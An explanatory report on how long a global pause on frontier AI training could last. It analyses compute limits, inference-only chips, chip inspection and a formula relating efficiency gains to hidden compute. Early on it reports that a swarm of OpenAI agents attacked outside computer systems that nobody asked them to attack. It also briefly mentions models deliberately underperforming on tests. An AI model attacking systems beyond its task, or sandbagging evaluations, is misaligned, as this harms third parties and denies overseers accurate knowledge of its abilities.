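# How long a global pause on frontier AI training could last: the October 2026 estimate of ten years or more

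## What a training pause limits and how it can end

A global training pause is an agreement among all countries able to train frontier AI not to train systems beyond a set limit. Frontier models are among the most capable at a given time. No such agreement is in force. An interdisciplinary report of October 2026 estimated that a properly implemented pause could last ten years or more. That estimate is hard to judge without knowing what the limit applies to and what would count as the end of the pause.

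By then at least a weaker version of the idea had supporters inside the AI industry. In late July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development as AI systems take over the research. It was signed by 1,386 people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In September one of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it now helps to build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Within two days the heads of other large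 AI companies had joined his call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

### Training a model and running it

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on data. Running a model, also called inference, means using those fixed numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Pause proposals target training because ten thousand chips working together are much harder to hide than a few.

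Restricting training also makes a pause less disruptive, since everyone can keep using existing models. But the pause has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. A finished model is a file, and the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte. According to Barnett, there is no known way to prove to a rival government that every copy of such a file has been deleted.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Barnett, drafted a treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers favour a long halt. Two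 models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would forbid developers from using the same compute to repeat even models that are now more than a year old. It would set a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model, which can raise its capability with much less compute than a new model would need.

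FLOP measure the total work. Inspectors also need a unit for how fast a mix of chips can do that work. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion operations per second. Dividing the total work by the chips' combined speed gives the time it takes. If chips run at half their rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 10,000 H100s take a little over two days to perform 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, take about four years. A cap on the size of unmonitored clusters can therefore stand in for a cap on FLOP. A four-year wait would deter most people, but it would still fit within a ten-year pause.

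### Why regulators would count chips

Governments would be worried about capability, but a limit on it would be hard to apply because capability is hard to measure. Barnett writes that nobody can tell exactly what a system will be able to do before its developer has trained it, and that the standard tests, called benchmarks, often miss important abilities and translate poorly into levels of risk. A developer might also make a model underperform on purpose. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, writes in *How to pace the US frontier* that auditors could probably catch this. But testing a finished model comes too late if the rule is meant to stop anyone from making it.

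Chips are expensive physical objects, and a few factories make virtually all of the best ones. The research group Epoch AI has counted them without inspectors. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports into an estimated world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

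This is good evidence that a government could find most of the chips, but weaker evidence that it could find enough of them, because a pause depends on the absolute number left over. If a government missed one percent of 15 million chips, 150,000 would remain, more than the upper figure Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

### Why a fixed limit lets stronger models through

Training efficiency measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Researchers raise it without new chips by finding better algorithms and data.

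Say a model needs 1,000 units of compute this year, and efficiency doubles every year. Next year the same model needs 500 units, and after ten years it needs about 1. Now suppose that a pause caps every training run at 100 units, which puts this model well out of reach on the day the pause begins. (All of these numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Years into the pause | Units needed for the forbidden model | What the 100-unit cap is worth, in units of year 0 |
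|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 250 | 400 |
| 3 | 125 | 800 |
| 4 | about 63 | 1,600 |
| 10 | about 1 | about 102,000 |

During the fourth year, the compute needed to train the forbidden model falls below the cap, so the cap no longer prevents anyone from training it, even though every party has complied. The last column shows that a run of 100 units in year 10 produces what would have taken over 100,000 units at the start.

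Assuming that efficiency doubles every year is also conservative. The estimates Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction in the compute needed each year. The model in the example would get under the cap in a little over two years at the threefold rate and in about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Those estimates are for a field where research is unrestricted, and a pause could change that. The treaty draft would restrict large training runs and also research into more efficient methods. Barnett thinks some research restriction of this kind would likely be necessary to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

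The other obvious remedy is to lower the cap as efficiency rises. Under the draft, the head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council made up, at first, of the United States and China. Anthropic's proposals for regulating AI companies address the same problem. The Decoder reports that the company wants to review compute thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace them with thresholds based on capability.

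A lower cap restricts only the chips that inspectors monitor, and with each gain in efficiency, a smaller hidden cluster is enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett considers the extreme case, in which someone could train such a model on a single consumer GPU. Control through compute would then probably be impossible.

### Pauses, slowdowns, and who does the stopping

A pause stops all training past a set limit, whereas a slowdown lets AI capability keep rising, but more slowly. The AI Futures Project lists both among its options for US regulation. For a pause, companies would have to spend all their computing power running existing models for outside customers. For a slowdown, they might have to spend at least 70% that way and another 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for building better models.

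Amodei proposes a slowdown that he calls pacing, which he writes "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, disagrees with that statement in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international deal.

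The July signatories asked for less than that. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later. The industry's statements therefore show that a global pause had become open to discussion by autumn 2026, but they are weak evidence of support for one.

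A company can also pause by itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a pause lasts as long as the company likes, and its competitors keep working. In June, Anthropic suggested a worldwide pause but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). The company said a real pause would need several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

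In late 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They guessed that a pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next country caught up, probably a couple of years later. The gaps between competitors may have changed since then. Still, these estimates show why a decade-long pause would have to cover every country capable of frontier training.

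### Four ways a pause ends

Governments might lift the pause because they think the danger has passed. The treaty draft suggests that the requirements for lifting it could include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) with years of demonstrated success, and a development project under global monitoring. Lifting a pause may still not be safe, since chips can pile up in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single lab that pauses while its compute keeps growing and can catch up afterwards. In this scenario, a twelve-month pause still lowers the total risk if it starts within roughly the first year, but a later pause raises the risk because the lab has a more dangerous model while it waits.

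A government might instead abandon the pause openly. North Korea signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it had nuclear weapons, and later announced its withdrawal. Inspections cannot prevent this, so the draft relies on sanctions and, in extreme cases, on other ways of disrupting the country's AI project. The time the other parties would have to respond depends on which chips and factories the pause left in place. Scher and colleagues admit that their version, which lets existing chips keep running existing models, might leave very little time. If the parties had dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

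A party might also break the pause secretly, by training a forbidden model on hidden chips or by misusing chips that inspectors believe they are monitoring. Leaders who suspect a rival of doing this, even wrongly, may decide it is safer to openly leave the agreement and train such a model themselves.

Finally, a pause might end because training becomes so efficient that someone can secretly train a forbidden model on too few chips for inspectors to track. Early in a pause, cheating takes a state or a very large company with a hidden data centre, but after enough efficiency gains a modest business could do it. In practice, there is no sharp line between this ending and an ordinary secret violation, because each gain in efficiency also shrinks the data centre that a cheating government would have to hide.

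How long a pause could last depends on when open abandonment, secret violation or overtaking would end it. Governments could also lift it deliberately, but the timing would reflect how long they wanted the pause rather than how long it could have lasted. They might lift a sturdy pause after three years because the safety research went well. Of the three endings that governments don't choose together, overtaking is the easiest to date because it depends mostly on quantities that someone can estimate: the compute a forbidden model needs, how quickly that requirement falls, and how much computing power the inspectors have missed.

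## The report's estimate and the conditions attached to it

The October 2026 report proposes enforcing a pause through the design of AI chips. David Krueger wrote it with a multidisciplinary team of 26 researchers. He teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI's dangers. He explained the plan to general readers in a Fortune article, *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), which is the source for the details below. In the article he also asks Congress for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium, so his claims about feasibility are those of an advocate.

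The estimate is that a properly implemented global pause could last ten years or more, depending on how fast AI training becomes more efficient and on other factors. How strong this claim is depends on how much "properly implemented" includes.

### Chips that can only run models

The chips in today's data centres can train or run any model. Only training changes a model's parameters, so an engineer could in principle design a chip that runs models well but is useless for training them.

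Krueger and his co-authors want factories to stop making chips for training and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved AI models. The new chips would replace those now in use. They call this a "hardwired" pause. A government that stole, seized or smuggled inference-only chips could not use them to build a more capable model.

The plan addresses the objection that rivals would carry on in secret. Once the replacement is complete, a government could cheat only if it had hidden many old chips or could make new ones in secret. Krueger thinks secret manufacture would be extremely difficult because chipmaking is so complex, and writes that the team's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of the old chips.

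That is a high percentage, but it matters who has the missing chips as well as how many there are. Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. One in a thousand of those is about 15,000, and the world total has grown since. A single owner running 15,000 H100s at half speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half, which is the most computation that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for one training run. The same chips would be of little use for frontier training if they were split among hundreds of owners who didn't know about each other. Krueger's figure also describes what governments could find, and how much they would find depends on how hard they look and how early they start.

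The plan would also help if a government openly left the treaty. Under the draft treaty, existing chips keep running existing models, so a country that left could return them to training almost at once. A country with only inference-only chips would first need to obtain chips that can train models. It is uncertain how long that would take, but Krueger's plan keeps the factories open, and they could presumably return to the old designs in much less than the decade a country might need if it had to rebuild the factories.

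### What "properly implemented" has to cover

The most obvious condition is the chips, whose engineering is unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of possible methods, rates inference-only chips as medium in feasibility and gives a timeline of one to four years. Some inference chips already on the market are unsuitable because their owners could probably use them for training without much effort. The catalogue's example is Amazon's Inferentia, and a blog post shows how to train models on it. Other chips may already be bad enough at training to be suitable, for instance because they can only carry out operations in a fixed order.

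The catalogue adds that designers should expect people to try hard to get around the limits they build in. This is a bigger problem for a ten-year pause than for a short one, because owners would have the chips in their own buildings and years to experiment on them. A trick that worked on one chip might work on every other chip of the same design. Data centres around the world would then be full of chips that could be used for training, which governments had meant to prevent.

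It is also unclear when the ten years would begin. Engineers would have to finish the new chips, and factories would have to make enough of them to replace the old ones. Until then, governments would have to make sure that owners of ordinary chips only ran permitted models on them, which specialists call inference-only verification. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) mentions two checks that might do this. In sampled recomputation, an inspector reruns a random sample of a data centre's declared jobs and compares the results. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator proves mathematically that it ran the declared computation, without revealing the data.

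Random sampling is effective at catching false declarations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one declared job in a hundred is really part of a forbidden training run, and that an inspector reruns 1,000 jobs picked at random. The chance of missing every false one is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But an inspector can only sample jobs that appear on the list, so Lui says the checks need to be combined with measures that account for undeclared computation.

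Lui sees some use in this work but warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into it. The alternative would be to let some training continue within agreed limits and verify that developers stay within them, which Lui considers arguably harder technically. Lui's objection seems stronger against inference-only chips than against inference-only verification, because governments can rewrite a rule much faster than they can replace millions of chips. Many AI safety experiments involve training models, so if researchers had no chips to train them on, the pause would delay some of the work it was supposed to make time for. Governments could avoid this by keeping some ordinary chips under guard, but they would then have to verify training at least at those sites.

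Another condition is that every country able to make or buy advanced chips takes part. Krueger writes that a pause is possible without trusting China. This is plausible for the later years of a hardwired pause, when China's intentions would matter less because it would have few chips to train on. It is harder to see how it applies at the beginning, when China would have to let others locate its existing chips and its chipmakers would have to stop producing chips for training. The United States would have to accept the same terms, and neither government would want to give up its training chips before the other did.

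Finally, somebody has to decide which models are approved. If the list of approved models can never change, the chips may be stuck running models from the year the pause began, with whatever faults those models have. But whoever can change the list can also use it to let a forbidden model through, so an agreement would have to specify who controls the list and how the other parties can check on them.

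People could still use AI under this plan, and Krueger says a pause need not tank the US economy. A Semafor commentary on a different plan gives that view some support. It argues that today's capabilities would be enough for years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately, as long as people built more data centres to deliver the benefits. New inference-only chips could fill those data centres without adding to anyone's ability to train models.

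### What kind of claim "ten years or more" is

The estimate is conditional and does not predict that governments will agree to a pause or keep one for ten years. Ten years is also not a guaranteed minimum, although "or more" suggests it is. The authors say that the duration depends on how fast training efficiency improves, so fast enough improvement could presumably bring it below ten years even if everyone did their part.

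According to Krueger's article, a pause also depends on how many existing chips escape the governments' search and how many new ones people make in secret.

A conditional estimate can be hard to prove wrong. If a pause collapsed in its third year because a government had hidden 50,000 chips, a defender of the estimate could reply that the governments hadn't implemented the pause properly. If "properly implemented" means that nobody has any hidden chips, then a long pause is nearly guaranteed and the estimate is not very informative. The 99.9% figure is useful because it shows roughly how much failure the estimate allows for, so other people can work out whether a pause would survive that much failure for ten years.

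### How long other proposals would last

Other proposals come with numbers too, but most of those numbers answer different questions.

Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty for a halt that could last decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances and keep current, safe AI applications available. The draft's compute limits would do little unless inspectors know where the chips are and what their owners do with them, so it relies on tracking the chips and verifying their use. The drafters warned in 2025 that advances in AI could weaken the agreement. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took four to five times as much compute as the draft allows. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a developer could match these models without breaking the limit within about a year and a half of their release. Lasting decades is therefore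 a goal that would require repeated cuts to the limits.

The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is shorter and starts later. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. The five years are part of the plan's timetable, not an estimate of how long such a pause could hold. Semafor describes the pause as lasting "a couple of years", which doesn't fit these dates. It also finds some of the plan's methods for preventing cheating "pretty far-out" and thinks the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics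 and greed all at once.

*Agreements Have a Clock* offers a more technical reason for doubt. It models two countries that both gain from cooperating but are each tempted to advance in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause even if both sides comply, so a secret project can close the same capability gap with the frozen frontier in less and less time. That time shrinks faster when the two countries are more alike. The model allows for cooperation if each country gains at least as much from it as it would cost to monitor the other closely enough to discourage cheating. Plan A therefore depends on whether monitoring can stay good enough for five years while the number of chips grows.

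A hardwired pause would stop much of that growth, which is probably the best reason to think it could last longer than Plan A's. Suppose the number of chips and their training efficiency both double every year, and a secret project always has the same share of a country's chips. After five years, the project can do 32 × 32, or 1,024, times as much training as at the start. If the number of training chips stays fixed and only efficiency doubles, the same increase takes ten years. These rates are invented, and the real ones may be quite different, but in this example ending the growth in training chips doubles the length of the pause, as long as the new chips can't be used for training.

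The AI Futures Project has also proposed that US companies devote most of their compute to serving customers and very little to building better models. It estimates that this would delay dangerous AI by about one year. That figure isn't directly comparable with the ten-year estimate, which is for how long governments could keep a ban in force. A five-year pause could delay dangerous AI by less than five years if research continued during the pause and developers caught up quickly afterwards.

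Anthropic's recent delay shows how much the two measures can differ. In late November 2026 the company said it had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights (its parameters) and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

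Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled how much a six-week pause would delay dangerous capabilities, and Lifland gives a median of two to three days. Both views can be right. Anthropic may lose much of its position in the race while the pause barely changes when somebody builds a dangerous model, because its competitors keep training and its own smaller experiments continue.

| Proposal or action | Duration | What the number is |
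|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause (Krueger and co-authors) | Ten years or more | Conditional judgement of how long a pause could last |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Potentially decades | Goal |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Five years, 2035 to 2040 | Goal, set by the plan's timetable |
| Compute reallocation (AI Futures Project) | About one year | Forecast of the delay to dangerous AI |
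| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Company decision |
| Effect of Anthropic's delay (AI Futures Project) | Two to three days | Model result, median |

None of these figures is an estimate of how long a pause would need to be. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them, and so wants a pause of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter (Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to twelve months), so the United States couldn't get that much time by slowing down on its own. Lifland would accept either Plan A or the draft treaty as the basis for an international deal. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and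 to try to slow China down in the meantime.

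## Calculating how long a pause could hold

The three factors Krueger names (efficiency gains, old chips that escape the search and new chips made in secret) are enough to roughly calculate how long a pause could last. The formula below is a simple illustration, not the method Krueger and his co-authors used to reach ten years. The values in the worked examples are also illustrations, not measurements.

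Calculating how long a pause could hold requires defining the point at which it stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing power sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. As training becomes more efficient, breaking the agreement takes less computing power, and each method of enforcement eventually fails. They call the point of failure the method's enforcement breaking point and measure it in FLOP or in chips. They don't date the breaking points, but they write that the pace of algorithmic and hardware progress determines how long today's methods remain viable. With a few assumptions, that pace can be used to estimate how many years a pause could hold.

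### The compute margin

Hidden capacity is the computing power that someone could use for training without the other parties detecting it. The compute margin is the training compute needed for a forbidden model, divided by the most that hidden capacity could supply in one training run. If the model takes 1,000 units of compute and the best-equipped cheater can supply one unit, the margin is 1,000 and the cheater has far too little compute to train the model secretly. Once the margin falls to 1, the cheater can train it.

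If efficiency doubles every year and the cheater's chips stay the same, the model needs only about one unit after ten years, so the pause holds for about that long.

The general version has three inputs. M is the compute margin on the day the pause begins, r is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, and h is the factor by which hidden capacity grows each year. After t years the forbidden model needs r^t times less compute, and the cheater can supply h^t times more. The margin is therefore M / (r × h)^t. It reaches 1 when (r × h)^t equals M, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the time:

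T = ln M / (ln r + ln h)

If hidden capacity doesn't grow, h is 1 and ln h is zero, which leaves T = ln M / ln r. The table uses a margin of 1,000 throughout.

| Yearly efficiency factor (r) | Efficiency doubles every | Years the pause holds, hidden capacity constant (h = 1) | Years the pause holds, hidden capacity growing 30% a year (h = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.5 months | 17.0 | 10.3 |
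| 2 | 12 months | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The growth of hidden capacity matters most when efficiency improves slowly. At r = 1.5, a cheater who adds 30% more chips a year shortens the pause by almost seven years. At r = 10, the same cheater shortens it by about four months, because the pause would be short anyway. So governments that slowed down AI research would have more reason to worry about smuggling and secret factories.

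Hidden capacity can also shrink, since chips wear out and inspectors may find some of them. If it falls by 20% a year (h = 0.8) while efficiency doubles each year, the pause holds for 14.7 years. If hidden capacity shrinks at least as fast as efficiency improves, the margin never runs out.

Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60 for a field where research is unrestricted. With a margin of 1,000, a pause could hold for 6.3 years if r is 3 and 1.7 years if r is 60. A ten-year pause would therefore require a margin much larger than 1,000, or efficiency that improves more slowly during the pause than it has until now.

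### What a ten-year claim requires

It is often more useful to run the calculation backwards. If someone says a pause could last ten years, what margin does that imply? With constant hidden capacity the answer is r multiplied by itself ten times:

| Yearly efficiency factor (r) | Margin needed for ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 58 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 59,049 |
| 10 | 10 billion |

If hidden capacity grows by 30% a year, each of these margins has to be about 14 times larger. Anyone who estimates ten years is committed to some combination of this kind, whether or not they state it. A sceptic can ask which combination they mean and whether the evidence supports it.

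The required margins differ so much because the duration grows only with the logarithm of the margin. If governments found 99.99% of the old chips instead of Krueger's 99.9%, they would miss a tenth as many. If the hidden chips all belonged to one cheater, the margin would then be ten times larger, which would add 3.3 years to the pause at r = 2 and 2.1 years at r = 3. Finding 99.999% would add the same again, but would presumably be much harder.

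To double the length of a pause through inspection alone, governments would have to square the margin, for instance from 1,000 to 1 million. Slowing efficiency gains lengthens the pause in proportion, whatever the margin. If efficiency doubles every two years instead of every year, any pause with constant hidden capacity lasts twice as long. With a margin of 1,000, reducing r from 2 to about 1.7 adds the same 3.3 years as the tenfold improvement in inspection.

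This makes a strong case for restricting research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data, so a durable halt would have to address all three, because advances in one could undo restrictions on another. The value of r during a pause therefore depends partly on policy, and a value measured beforehand may be a poor guide to it. Inspection still matters, because if a cheater already has enough hidden chips on the first day, the margin is below 1 and slowing down research comes too late.

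### Turning hidden chips into a margin

Calculating a margin from a number of chips also requires knowing how long a secret training run could last, because a cluster that runs twice as long does twice as much arithmetic. But very long runs are a waste of time, since a developer who starts later can use better methods. Epoch AI uses a simple model of this tradeoff to estimate the longest sensible training run in the AI industry.

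For a hidden cluster of fixed size, whose owner can't switch methods during a run, the longest run worth doing lasts 1 / ln r years. That is about 17 months at r = 2 and 11 months at r = 3. If a cheater at r = 2 starts one year before the margin runs out, the model needs twice as much compute as it would a year later. The run then takes almost three years and ends about five months later than if the cheater had waited.

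T is therefore the date when the quickest successful secret run could begin. The model would be finished later, so the other parties would have another 17 months to discover and stop the run if r = 2, or about five months if r = 10.

An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 10,000 of them perform about 2.3 × 10^26 in 17 months. The calculation uses 10,000 chips because Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of about that size are still mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a short summary of the paper, says that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though deliberate hiding may raise that number.

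Suppose a cheater has 10,000 hidden H100s and the forbidden model takes 10^27 FLOP. The margin is about 4.4, which lasts just over two years at r = 2. For the pause to hold for ten years, the cheater could have no more than about 43 chips. If the forbidden model took 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 hidden chips would leave a margin of about 440, which lasts almost nine years.

A pause can be enforceable on the day it begins and still be far from lasting ten years. At the start, inspectors have to find the clusters that are already dangerous. For the pause to last ten years, it must also keep cheaters from getting clusters that would become dangerous by year ten, which may be a thousand times smaller. This doesn't show that a ten-year pause is impossible, because nobody knows how much compute the forbidden model would take.

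### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula treats r as a constant, but discoveries don't arrive at a steady rate. A forecaster can instead guess a separate factor for each year, and the margin runs out when the product of these factors reaches M. For example, efficiency might triple in each of the first two years, while researchers used up ideas they already had, and then improve by a factor of 1.5 a year because governments had restricted the research. A margin of 1,000 would then last 13.6 years.

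Sudden leaps in training efficiency are more worrying. If efficiency otherwise doubled every year, a single discovery that made training a hundred times more efficient would shorten a pause by 6.6 years, whether it came in the first year or the third. Barnett writes that a new and dramatically more efficient approach to AI is possible, though speculative, and could make limits on training compute obsolete.

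Uncertainty about r also makes a single "best estimate" misleading. If r is equally likely to be 1.5, 2 or 3, a margin of 1,000 gives an average duration of 11.1 years, but there is a one in three chance that the pause holds for only 6.3 years. A government deciding whether to rely on the pause would probably care more about that chance than about the average.

Training compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. Developers can make an existing model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which researchers call inference scaling. If this took permitted models to a dangerous level, governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. But Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference scaling might need so many chips that they would only be feasible on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Post-training raises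 the same problem, and in both cases the true margin is smaller than one calculated from training a new model.

The largest uncertainty may be how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the training limits in proposed international agreements. Four of the proposals would ban training outright above a set figure, which ranges from 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to 10^27 FLOP in two others, a factor of 1,000. The drafters may have allowed for different safety margins, so these limits are not estimates of the dangerous level itself. But if that level is uncertain by a similar factor, then at r = 2 the duration is uncertain by about ten years, which is as long as the whole estimate. Barnett also warns that governments may recognise such a threshold only after crossing it.

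T also doesn't measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a case in which pausing delays a lab's next milestone by the full length of the pause, but the lab then makes up some of the lost time on later milestones. How much it makes up depends on how many training chips accumulate in the meantime, and Krueger's plan would presumably reduce that number.

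Finally, a pause can collapse politically well before it reaches its technical limit. In the baseline case of *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries plan to pause for 36 months, but the last review at which cooperation is still worthwhile for both comes in month 18.9. The baseline assumes that AI would otherwise go through its period of very fast progress in 18 months. Doubling that period to 36 months moves the last such review only to month 19.1. These numbers depend on the model's assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, but T is still best read as an upper limit on how long a pause could last if governments kept wanting it, and they might stop wanting it much sooner.

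### Lowering the limit as efficiency rises

The calculation so far covers hidden chips. For chips that inspectors monitor, governments would have to keep lowering the legal limit, and dividing it by r every year would keep pace with efficiency gains. The next table applies this to the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, with r = 2. The last column reduces the largest cluster the draft allows without monitoring, 16 H100s, at the same rate, so that a run at the limit would still take about four years on that cluster.

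| Years into the pause | Largest legal training run (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4 H100s |
| 4 | about 6 × 10^22 | 1 H100 |
| 10 | about 10^21 | 1/64 of an H100 |

After four years, inspectors would have to track every H100. After ten, they would have to track devices less powerful than a good gaming graphics card. At r = 3, they would have to track every H100 after about two and a half years.

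Lowering the limit restricts people who obey the rules less than the size of the reduction implies. If the limit falls by half while efficiency doubles, a developer with the latest methods can still train a model just as capable as before. The burden falls on everyone whose work hasn't become more efficient at the same rate. A team that trains models to study proteins may gain little from better ways of training chatbots, and a safety researcher who wants to repeat an old experiment needs as much compute as the original took. At r = 2, the limit would also drop below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring starts, in under seven years, and runs once too small to monitor would become illegal.

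Governments could make exceptions to a pause. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Exceptions like these are fairly easy to police while only a few companies can train anything near the limit. They get harder to police as the limit falls, because inspectors then have to tell narrow models from general ones in many more small runs.

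On the same panel Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated at the start of a pause, since most of the computing power sits in large data centres with known owners, but it becomes more persuasive with each row of the table. Because inspectors would monitor each chip individually, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could still control the chips they know about under a lower limit. But they also expect enforcement to become more expensive as more people gain the means to break the agreement. How soon Hodak's objection becomes serious therefore also depends on r, which is another reason to restrict research into efficiency.

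The essay *AI breakout time*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes setting the limit according to how much time it would leave for a response. It bases this approach on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The essay proposes that a skilled and well-funded team should always need at least two to three years to get from the best permitted AI to a gravely dangerous one. It sets the target this high because AI progress is hard to predict. A three-year target might turn out to give only one year, which is still enough time to act, while a one-year target might give only four months.

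The authority would have to intervene while two or three years of T remained. With a margin of 1,000 and a three-year reserve, it would have seven years before it had to tighten the rules at r = 2, 3.3 years at r = 3, and no time at r = 10.

The authority could tighten the rules by reducing the number of chips any one organisation may hold or by lowering the permitted level of capability. In the essay's toy example, somebody leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient, and the authority considers ordering the destruction of the most capable permitted model, so that everyone has to use its predecessor. This would hurt ordinary users more than a lower training limit would, because they would lose a model they already had. Other governments also could not reliably verify the deletion. The authority could not push developers back below the best models that anyone can already download,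 which the essay puts at only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

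## Measuring how fast training efficiency improves

How long a pause could hold depends heavily on r, the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. Krueger doesn't give a value for r, so checking the ten-year estimate requires choosing one. The main historical estimate for language models is a little under 3, but it describes the years before 2024, and it is unclear how much of that improvement would apply to a secret training run.

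### Reading a rate off old models

Researchers measure training efficiency by comparing models from different years that reach the same score and working out how much less compute the newer ones needed. The most direct way is to retrain the models. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown retrained popular image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

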